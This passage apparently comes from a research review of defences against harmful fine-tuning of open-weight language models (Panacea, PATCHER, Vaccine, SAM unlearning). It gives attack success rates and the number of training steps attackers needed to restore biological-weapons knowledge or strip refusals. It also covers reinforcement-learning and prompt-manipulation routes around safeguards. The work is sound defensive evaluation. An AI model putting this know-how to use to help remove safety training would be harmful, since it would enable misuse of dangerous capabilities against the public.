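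Wang and colleagues concluded that training before release could not suppress harmful learning well enough, so they developed Panacea, which repairs the model after fine-tuning. It searches for the weight change that most increases the loss on harmful answers and adds that change to the fine-tuned model. When the fine-tuning data was maths with 10% harmful data mixed in, Panacea lowered the harmful score to 20.1. The method suits a fine-tuning service, but an attacker with open weights would skip it.

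Rosati and colleagues measured delay for SAM-based unlearning more directly, by counting the training steps an attacker needed to restore biological weapons knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At four of five learning rates, accuracy on WMDP returned to at least 60% in 43 to 73 steps with SAM and 40 to 66 steps without it. At the lowest rate, neither model had fully recovered after 510 steps, when accuracy was 46% with SAM and 51% without. SAM's benefit in these tests was small and, at most learning rates, hard to distinguish from random variation.

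### Does simulating a longer attack help?

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* makes the best case for continuing this line of research. Its method, PATCHER, keeps the outer half of min-max training but drops the fixed radius. The developer runs a long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights, and trains the model to give safe answers with that change added. Reusing the same change for many updates reduces the computation needed.

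The main tests used full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets to attack Qwen2.5-1.5B, then measured the attack success rate on three sets of prompts. PATCHER had the lowest rate in all nine combinations. Vaccine had a higher rate than ordinary safety training in eight and matched it in the ninth.

PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training varied widely with the fine-tuning dataset. On AdvBench, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on one dataset was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. Simulating longer attacks during training can clearly help, but the benefit may almost disappear when the attacker uses different data.

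The theory behind PATCHER also suggests a limit. Its training uses an approximate gradient, and the paper bounds the relative error of that gradient by roughly

η[aT_attack + b(T_attack − T_sim)],

where η is the learning rate, a and b are constants, T_attack is the number of steps the attacker takes and T_sim is the number the developer simulates. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term depends only on the attacker, who can enlarge both by training for longer after release. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller, but it doesn't remove the defender's problem of having to choose first.

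### What is delay worth?

Researchers broadly agree that current defences fail against a persistent attacker, but differ on how much that matters. Qi and colleagues compare evaluating these defences to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert burglar with common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to buyers even though no safe is impregnable. Similarly, Qi and colleagues argue that a defence against a limited threat, such as accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, is still progress if its developers state the limit clearly.

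Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the model, from security, where someone is. They recommend slowing harmful learning only in the first case.

Delaying the loss of safety is most useful in a fine-tuning service, because the provider can cap the amount of training. If a defence holds for twice as long as the cap allows, its later failure doesn't matter to the provider. The developer would have to show this for the actual cap with several kinds of harmful data, and the cap would have to cover repeated runs on the same model. The tuned Booster result on Qwen3-8B suggests that such protection is possible, but Vaccine's results are uneven, so a provider could not assume it.

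When a model's weights are open, the defender cannot limit how long an attacker fine-tunes it. The defender might train against longer attacks, but the attacker can then choose an even longer one. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that resistance to one training budget is no evidence of resistance to a larger one.

The comparison with safes also fails for published models. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but one person who removes a model's refusals can share the result with everyone, and people have already uploaded thousands of such models to Hugging Face. Only the first attacker bears the extra cost of defeating the defence. That cost can also be small. If a defence had made the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo a hundred times more expensive, the attack would still have cost less than twenty dollars.

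Slowing harmful fine-tuning could still discourage people with little skill or patience, at least until someone shares an altered version. It could also give a developer or regulator time to react, although they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, a delay of a few dozen training steps offers very little protection.

### Which tests are missing

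None of these studies tested a min-max defence on a model with more than nine billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, but without adding a defence. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter versions, so size alone did not protect them. A larger model might benefit more from min-max training because its basin is wider in random directions, but this is untested.

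The attacks were also mostly supervised, meaning that the attacker trains the model to copy harmful answers. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the attacker instead rewards the model for harmful answers it produces itself. *Token Buncher* (2025) cites preliminary experiments in which such attacks readily bypassed existing defences. Min-max methods especially need testing against these attacks, because Booster, T-Vaccine and others base their protection on the loss on fixed harmful answers, and training on a reward could push the weights in other directions.

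No one designed an attack to defeat Vaccine, VAA or SAM-based refusal training, although Qi and colleagues consider such adaptive attacks essential to any claim of security. The VAA result on Zephyr most needs this test. It also needs to be repeated with several random seeds, longer training and full fine-tuning, and with a check that the model can still write useful answers.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run an open model themselves can also misuse it without changing its weights, by manipulating its prompts or internal signals, and that this takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Developers of open models seldom publish evidence about what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), their public documents in mid-2025 gave no sign that they were testing this thoroughly.
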